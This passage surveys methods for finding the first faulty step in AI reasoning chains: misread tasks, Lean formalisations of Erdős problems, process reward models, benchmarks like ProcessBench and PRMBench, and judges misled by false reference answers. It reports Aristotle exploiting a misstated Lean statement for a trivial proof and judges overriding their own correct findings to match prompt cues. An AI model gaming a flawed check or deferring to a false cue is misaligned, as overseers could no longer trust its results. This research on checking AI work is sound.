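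The best-known classification of agent failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed for systems in which several agents work together. Across 1,642 runs, 26% of failures involved disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), drifting away from the task (7.4%), or going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%). Disobeying requirements belongs to a wider category, specification and system design, which accounts for 44.2% of failures. Misreading accounts for less than that, because much of the category consists of agents repeating steps or not recognising that they had finished. Even 26% is probably too high an estimate for misreading, since an agent can understand a requirement and still fail to meet it.

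One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell misunderstanding from inability. They asked a team of coding agents for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and the agents wrote a program that used a small fixed list of words. When they explicitly ruled out a fixed list, the agents still used one. We can't tell from the result whether the agents misread the new instruction or couldn't carry it out, though vague wording was evidently not the problem.

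A model can misread its task late in a run. Fan and colleagues had people label each step of 1,000 agent runs. In customer-service conversations, the first error tended to come late, often when the agent broke a company policy or misinterpreted a requirement the user had just added. In two sets of research questions, many first errors came at step 1, but these were frequently malformed tool calls or failures to form a workable search plan, so an error at the first step is not necessarily a misreading.

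### Comparing the stated task with the one pursued

To find a misreading, a checker has to compare the chain with the question as well as check that its steps are consistent. The safest way to begin is to write down the objective and its conditions before reading the chain, because someone who reads the chain first may adopt its interpretation. In the pen problem, the objective is to find the change from £20. The conditions are that there are four pens, each costs £3, and 25% comes off the total for all four.

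The checker then goes through the chain and notes what each step is meant to find and which conditions it uses. Steps 1 and 2 calculate the full price of four pens, which the question requires. (Step 1 gets the price wrong, but that price is the right thing to calculate.) Step 3 calculates a quarter of the price of one pen. In the list, the discount applies to the total, so this is the first mismatch. Steps 4 and 5 calculate the amount to pay and the change, as the question asks. A checker who compared only the overall goal would find no mismatch, because the goal throughout the chain is to find the change from £20.

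The last test is whether correcting the reading changes the outcome. It does for step 3, because taking the discount off the total leads to £11. The chain that misreads the offer as one free pen in every four already reaches £11, so correcting it would not change the outcome.

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the pens example. In a longer chain, the model has to continue from the corrected step, and one success could be luck. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) return to the point before a faulty step and sample several continuations, so that they can attribute differences in outcome to what the model does from there. Continuations succeeded nearly twice as often when the retained steps were free of errors as when they still contained one. A test for a misreading should therefore cut the chain before the model first adopts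 it, since a later cut would leave the misreading in place.

Two experiments suggest that this kind of comparison helps the models themselves. Yoshida and colleagues told models to check at each step whether they had extracted all the problem's conditions and whether they had introduced assumptions it didn't state. Accuracy improved for three families of models. But the prompt also told the models to check that each theorem they used was applicable, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better reading. Pan and colleagues gave a team of coding agents an extra check against the task's overall objective, and the team's success rate improved by 15.6%.

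The comparison depends on an accurate list of conditions. A judge model that tends to interpret discounts the way the solver does will write "25% off one pen" in its own list and find no mismatch. Having two people or two different models write the list independently may help. Where their lists differ, either one of them has misread the task or the wording allows more than one reading.

### When several readings are defensible

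If the question's wording had been "25% off a pen", taking the discount off one pen would have been a reasonable reading, and a chain that reached £8.75 would contain no error. A reference answer of £11 would then reflect the evaluator's reading. Step 3 of the pen chain is an error only because the words "off the total" rule out that reading.

A question often doesn't contain all the information needed to interpret it correctly. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini, 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 answers on which the researchers reached a definite verdict, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 correctly answered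 a different, often trivial, question.

The usual cause of these 50 answers was a technical term with more than one accepted meaning, such as "completeness", which has a strong and a weak form. The database explains which conventions it uses, but the researchers hadn't given Aletheia that explanation. Some of the problem statements were also faulty, so it would be unfair to the agent to call most of these answers misreadings. The answers were useless to someone who wanted the intended problem solved, but a search for the first false step would have found none.

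It therefore makes sense to judge the reasoning under the interpretation the model adopted, and to judge that interpretation separately. Whether the interpretation was reasonable depends on whether the wording allows it and whether the model had information that ruled it out. A model that identifies two possible readings can also state which one it has chosen, or ask for clarification. MAST counts proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking as a failure, which places the error in the agent's decision not to ask.

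Sometimes a task has no single intended answer. Huo and colleagues point out that the same request to an agent can have several acceptable responses, and that what is acceptable may depend on the user's role, such as product manager or technical lead. Feng and colleagues set aside 12 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The database's wording is also partly a matter of judgement. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the database, worked out the most sensible version of each.

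### When every step is certain to be valid

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, every step follows, so the only thing left to check is whether the formal statement expresses the question that someone asked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that acceptance by a proof assistant doesn't establish this.

The question arose publicly in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In the Lean community forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Nguyễn asked whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

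cameronfreer, in *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, sets out the version that Aristotle proved. Take k number bases d₁, …, dₖ, each at least 2, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dₖ − 1) ≥ 1

Then every natural number is a sum of k numbers, one for each base, where each number uses only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For example, 15 is 13 + 1 + 1, and 13 in base 3 is 111.

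A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d. So the claim is that every natural number is a sum of entries from the combined list of powers, which for these bases begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By a known result, Brown's criterion, this is true if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1.

Let p be the next entry. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the next power of d. Since dᵐ is at least p, each of these sums is at least (p − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, so the earlier entries add up to at least p − 1, as the criterion requires.

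The short proof depends on the 1s at the start of the list, which are the powers d⁰, so it doesn't apply to a harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, that excludes them. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list would then begin 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum would equal 1, 2, 5 or 6. The harder version therefore covers only sufficiently large numbers. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

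In Nguyễn's thread, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version of the problem, which Erdős had posed in two problem collections in 1997, but added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. In Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao attributes the difference to a key hypothesis that Erdős omitted. Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant what he wrote in 1997.

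Whether Aristotle answered the wrong question therefore depends on which source one compares it with. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the database's page. Aristotle did not misread the problem as given on that page. Its proof does answer an easier question than the one in the 1996 paper, but Erdős made that change himself when he restated the problem in 1997.

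The translation into Lean can also introduce the error. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof for Erdős problem 480 by exploiting a mistake in the formal statement. A benchmark of Erdős problems from the research group Epoch AI requires a model to prove either a Lean statement or its negation, so a model could earn credit for a trivial proof if the conjecture is misstated.

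*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems stated in Lean, documents such a flaw in Erdős problem 728. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be larger than εn, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n is a trivial solution when n is large, because both products equal n!·n! and a + b exceeds n by n, which is far more than C log n. The corrected statement rules out this solution by also requiring that a + b exceed n by at most some larger multiple of log n.

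*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle first settled one version of the vaguely worded problem. They then extended the argument to the version that mathematicians on the database's forum had identified as the intended one, so correcting the reading did not mean discarding the result.

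## Checking the steps in order

Models write most of their reasoning in ordinary prose, which a proof assistant can't check directly, so a person or another model has to judge it. The most direct way is to split the reasoning into steps and check them in order. The checker compares the first step with the question, and each later step with the question and the steps before it. It stops at the first step that fails and names it. If no step fails, it reports that the reasoning is sound.

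In the pen chain, the checker needs to make only one judgement. Four pens at £3 each don't cost £14, so it picks step 1 and never reaches the misread discount. A checker that allows mistakes that are later corrected would have to read step 2 before it could accept step 1, so it can't judge each step before reading the next.

The method gets harder as chains get longer, because the judge must assess every step correctly up to and including the first error. Suppose a judge is right about each step 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. If the first error is at step 3, the judge has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of identifying it. If the error is at step 20, the chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Even a careful judge can miss a flaw that shows only when a later step builds on it.

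### Where one step ends

The result also depends on how the checker divides the chain. Suppose the first two steps of the pen chain formed one paragraph: "Four pens at £3 cost £14. No, four times three is twelve, so they cost £12." A judge might well pass this paragraph because it ends with the right cost. It would then name the discount step instead. If steps 3 to 5 also formed one paragraph, the judge would reject all of it, and someone would still have to work out whether the misreading or the subtraction caused the error.

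Line breaks usually mark the steps, but models use them unevenly. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, some solutions had a blank line after every fragment and others ran several inferences together. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. In fewer than 0.5% of cases the model also altered the text, so they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

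He, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* that very small steps give a judge more chances to make a mistake, while very large ones mix sound and unsound reasoning. They therefore judge small steps, then merge neighbours with the same verdict into a unit they call a thought. Steps 3 to 5 of the pen chain would become one incorrect thought that begins at the misreading. The boundaries then depend less on how the model laid out its text, but a wrong verdict now moves a boundary as well as mislabelling a step.

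### Why the labellers of PRM800K stopped at the first error

To train a model to check steps, developers need steps that someone has already judged. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) hired people to judge the steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

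A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also moved the solution forward. Every other step was negative, so a step could be labeled negative because it was unreasonable, even if it wasn't false. The rule that Yeadon and colleagues later used would have accepted such a step.

The labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best checker trained so far. Lightman and colleagues expected to learn most from these, because the checker must have missed a mistake in each one. Only 14% of the solutions reached the correct answer, although 73% of the individual steps were correct.

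In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers could write their own step when all the proposed ones were bad, and the solution then continued. Many solutions contained sensible remarks but didn't get much closer to an answer. In the later phase, labelling ended at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake so that they could compare training on step labels with training on final answers alone. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that there are no mistakes. For a wrong one, both show that a mistake exists, and step labels also show where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given step-based training a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. Stopping also reduced the labelling work, since a person who has no answer to check against has to find the first mistake anyway to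 decide whether a solution is correct. ProcessBench stops at the first mistake because people disagree about whether valid algebra on a wrong value counts as correct.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that the chains in such datasets end at the first error. A checker trained on them sees many mistakes but hardly ever a recovery from one.

### Turning scores into a location

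A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a chain. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form. After step t, the PRM reads the question x and the steps so far, and computes

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

where f is the network's raw output and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If the label y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

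−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 when the step is correct and 2.30 when it isn't, so confident mistakes change the network most.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose between whole solutions. They multiplied each solution's step scores to estimate the probability that every step was correct, then picked the solution with the highest product. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. But a PRM can be good at ranking solutions without being good at finding where a solution went wrong.

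To locate an error, an evaluator needs a rule for reading the scores. Suppose a PRM gives scores of 0.45, 0.93, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30 to the five steps of the pen chain.

| Rule | Step it names |
|---|---|
| First score below 0.5 | 1 |
| First score below 0.4 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 3 |
| First score below 0.1 | None |

The same scores can point to different steps, depending on which of three rules is used. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the 0.5 threshold. For some PRMs, Zheng and colleagues instead chose whichever threshold worked best on the school problems in ProcessBench and applied it to the harder ones. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, pick the lowest-scoring step to decide where a model should start rewriting. The drawback of that rule for diagnosis is that even a chain with no errors has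 a lowest-scoring step.

### Judges that write a critique first

A PRM of this kind has to score a step in a single pass, without writing out any intermediate work, whereas a prompted judge model can write down its checks before it names a step. In one ProcessBench case, the problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, tested this identity with θ = 30° and found that the two sides had opposite signs. It named the step with this claim as the first error, as the human annotators had.

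A generative verifier combines the two approaches. It writes a critique of a step, then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. The score comes from the model's raw preferences for the two words, q(yes) and q(no):

r = exp(q(yes)) / (exp(q(yes)) + exp(q(no)))

Writing the critique takes more computation than giving only a score, and the verifier may need to be able to solve the problem itself. He, Mu and colleagues see this as a weakness on difficult questions, where help with checking would be most useful.

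A judge can also read the same chain several times. The pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times in parallel and accepts it only if every check does. If each check independently caught 40% of flawed proofs, eight would catch 98%. But if each also rejected 5% of sound proofs, eight would reject 34% of them. Repeated checks by the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are probably smaller. On balance the method helped, and the pipeline clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out set of proofs. But that test only measured how well it detected flawed proofs, and checks that reject the same proof may disagree about which step is wrong.

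### Step labels from formal tools

Human labels are expensive, and labels from rollouts depend on how well a model can finish the chain. Formal tools are a third source of labels. FOVER, a method covered in the survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, labels the steps of formal arguments using the proof assistant Isabelle and Z3, a program that solves logical formulas. A PRM trained on those labels then has to apply what it learned to ordinary prose.

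*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence of a prose proof as correct or incorrect. A model writes the proof, and with each sentence it writes a line of Lean that carries out the same step. The researchers withhold Lean's output from the model because they want to keep the mistakes it would otherwise repair. Lean then checks the lines in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. This produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

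Lean can reject a line for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, such as a rewrite applied in the wrong direction, so a second model classifies each failure. To test the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that were mostly formal. Even in the two largest remaining types, the judge considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A pass from Lean is therefore much stronger evidence that a sentence is correct than a failure is that it is wrong.

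One proof in the collection establishes an inequality, introduces a new symbol at step 19, and stops before reaching its conclusion. The labelling convention marks the last step incorrect, although nothing in the proof is false. The four commercial models the researchers tested accepted all 19 steps.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses symbolic checking to build faulty chains with a controlled error. This avoids having to find the first error afterwards, but planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

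### ProcessBench

The 3,400 annotated solutions in ProcessBench also serve as a test for checkers. For each one, the checker must name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. It gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the step that the human annotators chose.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on flawed solutions and b on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

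A checker that identifies the right step in 60% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72, or 72%. The ordinary average is 75%. The difference is larger for checkers that do much better on one kind of solution than the other. A checker that passes everything scores 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, so its F1 is 0, although the ordinary average is 50%.

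| Checker | Tested in | F1, averaged over the four problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on rollout labels | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 2026 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 2026 | 79.8 |
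| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 2026 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 2026 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 2026 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 2026 | 84.9 |

In the 2024 scores from Zheng and colleagues, prompted models that could reason at length did best, and all the checkers did worse on Olympiad problems than on school problems. On the hardest set, o1-mini scored 82.4, which combines its 91.7% accuracy on sound solutions with the 74.8% of flawed solutions in which it named the right step.

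The 2026 scores, from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, don't show that newer models are worse than o1-mini, because the prompts differ. The older test required one step number, while the newer one required a label for every step and an overall verdict. The newer test also counted answers that didn't follow the format as wrong.

A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on PRM800K, came within two points of Claude Sonnet 5 on ProcessBench. But it scored only 63.1 on Hard2Verify, against 86.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. Hard2Verify uses difficult open-ended problems, and in this test it measured only whether a checker's verdict on the whole solution was right. The small model had probably learned the kind of solution and the labelling habits that PRM800K shares with ProcessBench. If so, a high ProcessBench score is no longer good evidence of how a checker would do on harder material.

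The small model trained on Lean labels shows the reverse pattern, with 72.8 on Hard2Verify and only 74.9 on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the two sets of labels treat true but unjustified steps differently. Lean rejects such a step at once, while the ProcessBench annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity. In a related training run, the number of cases where the verifier flagged a step earlier than the human label rose from 158 to 379. This fits the explanation, but nobody has checked whether those early flags were reasonable.

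### Finer types of error

ProcessBench doesn't record what kind of error a checker missed. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories. The table compares people with the strongest PRM in the original test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

| What the checker has to handle | People | PRM |
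|---|---|---|
| A redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| A claim that contradicts established facts | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| A step that contradicts another step | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| A rule that is valid elsewhere but not in this problem | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| A false claim made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| A missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| A subtly altered statement that still looks right | 82.1 | 71.2 |
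| Several different correct solutions, with no error | 96.2 | 99.4 |

Apart from the last category, which only tests for false alarms, the gap is smallest for confident false claims. Missing conditions are much harder for the PRM, perhaps because no sentence in the chain is false. The gap is largest for redundant steps, but these aren't false either, so a search for the first false step shouldn't flag them.

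Overall, people scored 83.8, and the best model, a version of Gemini 2.0 that reasons before answering, scored 68.8. The human score isn't an upper limit, since some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the cases approved just over 92% of GPT-4o's edits.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.6 for a 14-billion-parameter verifier, which closes a little over a third of the gap. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four frontier models on the same cases with a stricter measure, the share in which the model found the first error. None exceeded 48.6%. Redundancy and circular reasoning can't fully explain these scores, because they make up only about a quarter of the cases.

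### Chains that repair their own mistakes

Newer reasoning models often try an approach, detect a problem and backtrack, so the first false step in a long chain may not contribute to a wrong answer.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 long chains in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each chain into about 16 sections, each dealing with one subtask, and people marked every section that contained an error. They also marked where the model reconsidered its work, and 67.8% of these reflections didn't help it reach the right answer. A phrase such as "wait, let me check" is therefore weak evidence that the model then fixed an error.

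Checkers had to find every faulty section of a chain. The best one, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%. This is the usual F1, which combines the share of flagged sections that were faulty with the share of faulty sections that were flagged, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score. In these results from early 2025, models trained to reason at length had no advantage, and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o mini. The PRMs' scores were distributed differently on long chains, so He, Li and colleagues set a new threshold, flagging any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average.

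Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, isolated the effect of self-repair by measuring how often three PRMs accepted two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made a mistake and fixed it.

| PRM | No mistakes | A repaired mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
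| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues count the rejections as failures, although rejecting these solutions is correct if the checker's task is to find any false step. But a checker that rejects nearly three-quarters of repaired solutions is little help in judging whether the final argument holds.

They replace the assumption that everything after the first error is wrong with two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. The rules give different labels for the pen chain:

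| Step | Stop at the first error | All later steps are wrong | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost £14 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2. No, £12 | No label | Wrong | Right |
| 3. The discount is £0.75 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. £11.25 to pay | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5. The change is £8.75 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the last column distinguishes the repaired slip from the misreading. The final change from right to wrong comes at step 3, which is also the decisive step. In a longer chain, the final change may not be the decisive step, for example if the model makes a separate mistake in an approach that it later abandons.

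Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model apply the rules to produce 1.7 million training examples. The PRM trained on these examples scored an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators labelled the test steps, presumably by the same rules, which would favour this PRM.

Propagation also requires judging which steps depend on earlier ones. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, doesn't assume that an early error invalidates every later step. For example, a wrong temperature at step 2 may not affect how someone labels the tubes at step 5.

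When a model corrects its own mistake, the correction can help a checker find the step that was wrong. Under the labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a judge marks a step incorrect if later reasoning corrects it, even if the chain ends with the right answer. He, Mu and colleagues look for text acknowledging a mistake, ask a judge which earlier step caused it, and then have the judge assess the steps in between. This takes less mathematical skill than solving the problem, because the chain often includes an explanation of the mistake. The method doesn't work for chains that end with a wrong answer, since they may contain no acknowledgement of the error. In those chains, the researchers mark every step that reappears in the final write-up as flawed, which inevitably includes some sound steps.

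Both methods let the judge read past the step in question, and so does GPRM. For each step, GPRM receives the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. Without the later steps, the verifier found the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. With them, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, largely because it no longer flagged useful detours as errors. On ProcessBench, GPRM scored 75.8, against 74.3 for the best earlier PRM in the comparison. The gain may be small because ProcessBench's shorter solutions contain fewer detours.

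Reading ahead requires a finished chain, which is already available when someone is investigating a failure. GPRM was trained on mathematics, but it also found the earliest error in 54% of agent runs on a separate benchmark, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 when prompted directly.

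## What changes when the judge is shown the correct answer

A judge that is shown the correct answer can score well at detecting errors without being good at checking reasoning, because it can reject a chain with the wrong final answer without checking any steps. In the pen problem, it can reject the chain that ends in £8.75 without finding the misread discount. It may also pass a chain that contains a misreading but happens to reach the correct answer of £11.

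### Eight judges, with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect on the 237 physics solutions in which they had looked for the first false step. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, and the researchers kept only those that need several steps and have an exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely. 130 solutions were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained a reasoning error. Eight judge models, ranging from the open model Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, decided whether each solution contained an error and, if so, named the first false step.

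In the first condition, the judges saw only the question and the solution. In the second, the prompt also included the reference answer, presented as a proposal that might be wrong. In the third, the prompt presented the reference answer as correct, but included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

| Average over the eight judges | No answer | Unverified answer | Certified answer |
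|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| Exact localisation | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Exact localisation is the share of the 107 flawed solutions in which the judge names the labelled step.

A program that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference detects flawed solutions better than the average judge. It catches all 83 solutions with wrong answers, misses the other 24 flawed ones, and passes all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (the average of 83/107 and 1). The best judge without the answer, Claude Fable 5, reached 0.844. But the program can't identify which step is wrong, because it doesn't read the reasoning.

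The judges' gains came from the solutions that this rule can catch. With the certified answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 0.299. Qwen3-32B flagged almost as many of these as Claude Fable 5 (0.962 against 0.988), although its balanced accuracy without the answer was barely better than guessing.

When the judges were shown the certified answer, the share they flagged of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers fell by 0.083. The 95% interval runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so there may have been no real change, but a gain near 0.299 is very unlikely. The judges also passed more of the sound solutions. Among solutions with right answers, these two effects nearly cancelled out, and balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

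Exact localisation rose partly because the judges flagged more solutions. They missed 38% of the flawed solutions without the answer and about 17% with it. When a judge did flag a flawed solution, it named the right step 42% of the time without the answer and 45% of the time with it. The judges also placed more flags after the first false step (35%, up from 21%). This suggests that some judges worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped too soon, although the experiment can't confirm that. Some improvement remained after Yeadon and colleagues corrected for steps that a judge could hit by chance. The corrected score rose from 0.199 to 0.306, on a scale where 0 is random placement and 1 is perfect.

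The judges did slightly worse when they were shown the steps one at a time, without the conclusion or the reference answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.614 and exact localisation was 0.196. This may be because they normally use the conclusion as a clue, but judging each step separately also gives them more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Changing only the certified answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the judges, keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer that the prompt presented as correct.

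They first took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the judges that each solution's own answer was correct. In the pen problem, the judge would see the original chain and be told that the change is £8.75. The judges flagged these solutions at a rate 0.659 lower than when they had the true answer and 0.389 lower than when they had no answer, so the false assurance had an effect beyond depriving them of the true answer.

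Showing judges a false answer also made them abandon errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge working without the answer had named exactly the labelled step. Judges passed 98 of these solutions when shown the false answer, but only 2 when shown the true one.

The researchers then took 50 sound solutions and told the judge that a wrong answer, which another model had given to the same question, was correct. The flagging rate was 0.580 higher than when the judge was shown the true answer. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the judge placed the error in a step before the conclusion. The output format may have encouraged this because it asked for a step number with any reported error, although the judge could have given the last step. Someone debugging the solution would have been pointed to a specific error, even though the solution was sound according to the labels.

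Stronger judges were no less vulnerable to being misled. When the prompt labeled the solution's wrong answer as correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flag rate fell from 84% to 27% and Claude Fable 5's fell from 83% to 19%.

Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16, and used corrected answers in their own tests. If a model's answer matches a wrong reference answer, a judge shown that reference has a reason to accept the faulty reasoning.

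An earlier study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), found that false solutions also made models' marks less accurate but left the ranking of the answers intact. A judge that ranks answers well may therefore look reliable but still give the wrong marks.

Judges don't always defer to a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether answers to factual questions matched a reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. Many models rejected answers that matched the false reference, apparently because they knew the true answer. On science questions, GPT-4o's matching accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was chosen at random, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was plausible.

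This may partly explain why the physics judges deferred more. A wrong answer to a hard physics question is often plausible, and a judge may not know the right one. GPT-5 was also much better at following the false references, with at least 95% accuracy on every question set. The matching task requires judges to follow the reference, but the same tendency could make a judge of reasoning easier to mislead.

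*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that gather evidence before they decide, describes a similar failure. Frontier judges often reached the correct conclusion in their own words and then overrode it to agree with a cue in the prompt. Smaller models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence. The cue occasionally helped by leading the judge to make a check it had skipped.

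People can also be swayed by a conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who read models' reasoning about moral questions reported more errors when the final verdict disagreed with the benchmark's label, even if the reasoning contained no planted error.

### The 24 flawed solutions with right answers

The result for right answers rests on only 24 solutions, and most of their errors did little harm.

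| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an approach that the model abandoned, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a side claim that the answer didn't need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| In numbers or algebra, without changing the result | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

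In one algebra case, the same wrong factor appeared in two parts of a calculation and cancelled out. Missing such an error may do no harm, but the judges had the annotators' instructions, so they should have flagged it.

The two solutions in the last row reached the correct answer by luck. One question asked how many values in a certain physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values above zero come in equal pairs. The two it counted are different (about 11.79 and 11.85), but both are below 14, so its count was correct. The other question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is placed on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the question was about frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. Two solutions are too few to show whether certification makes judges miss this kind of error more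 often.

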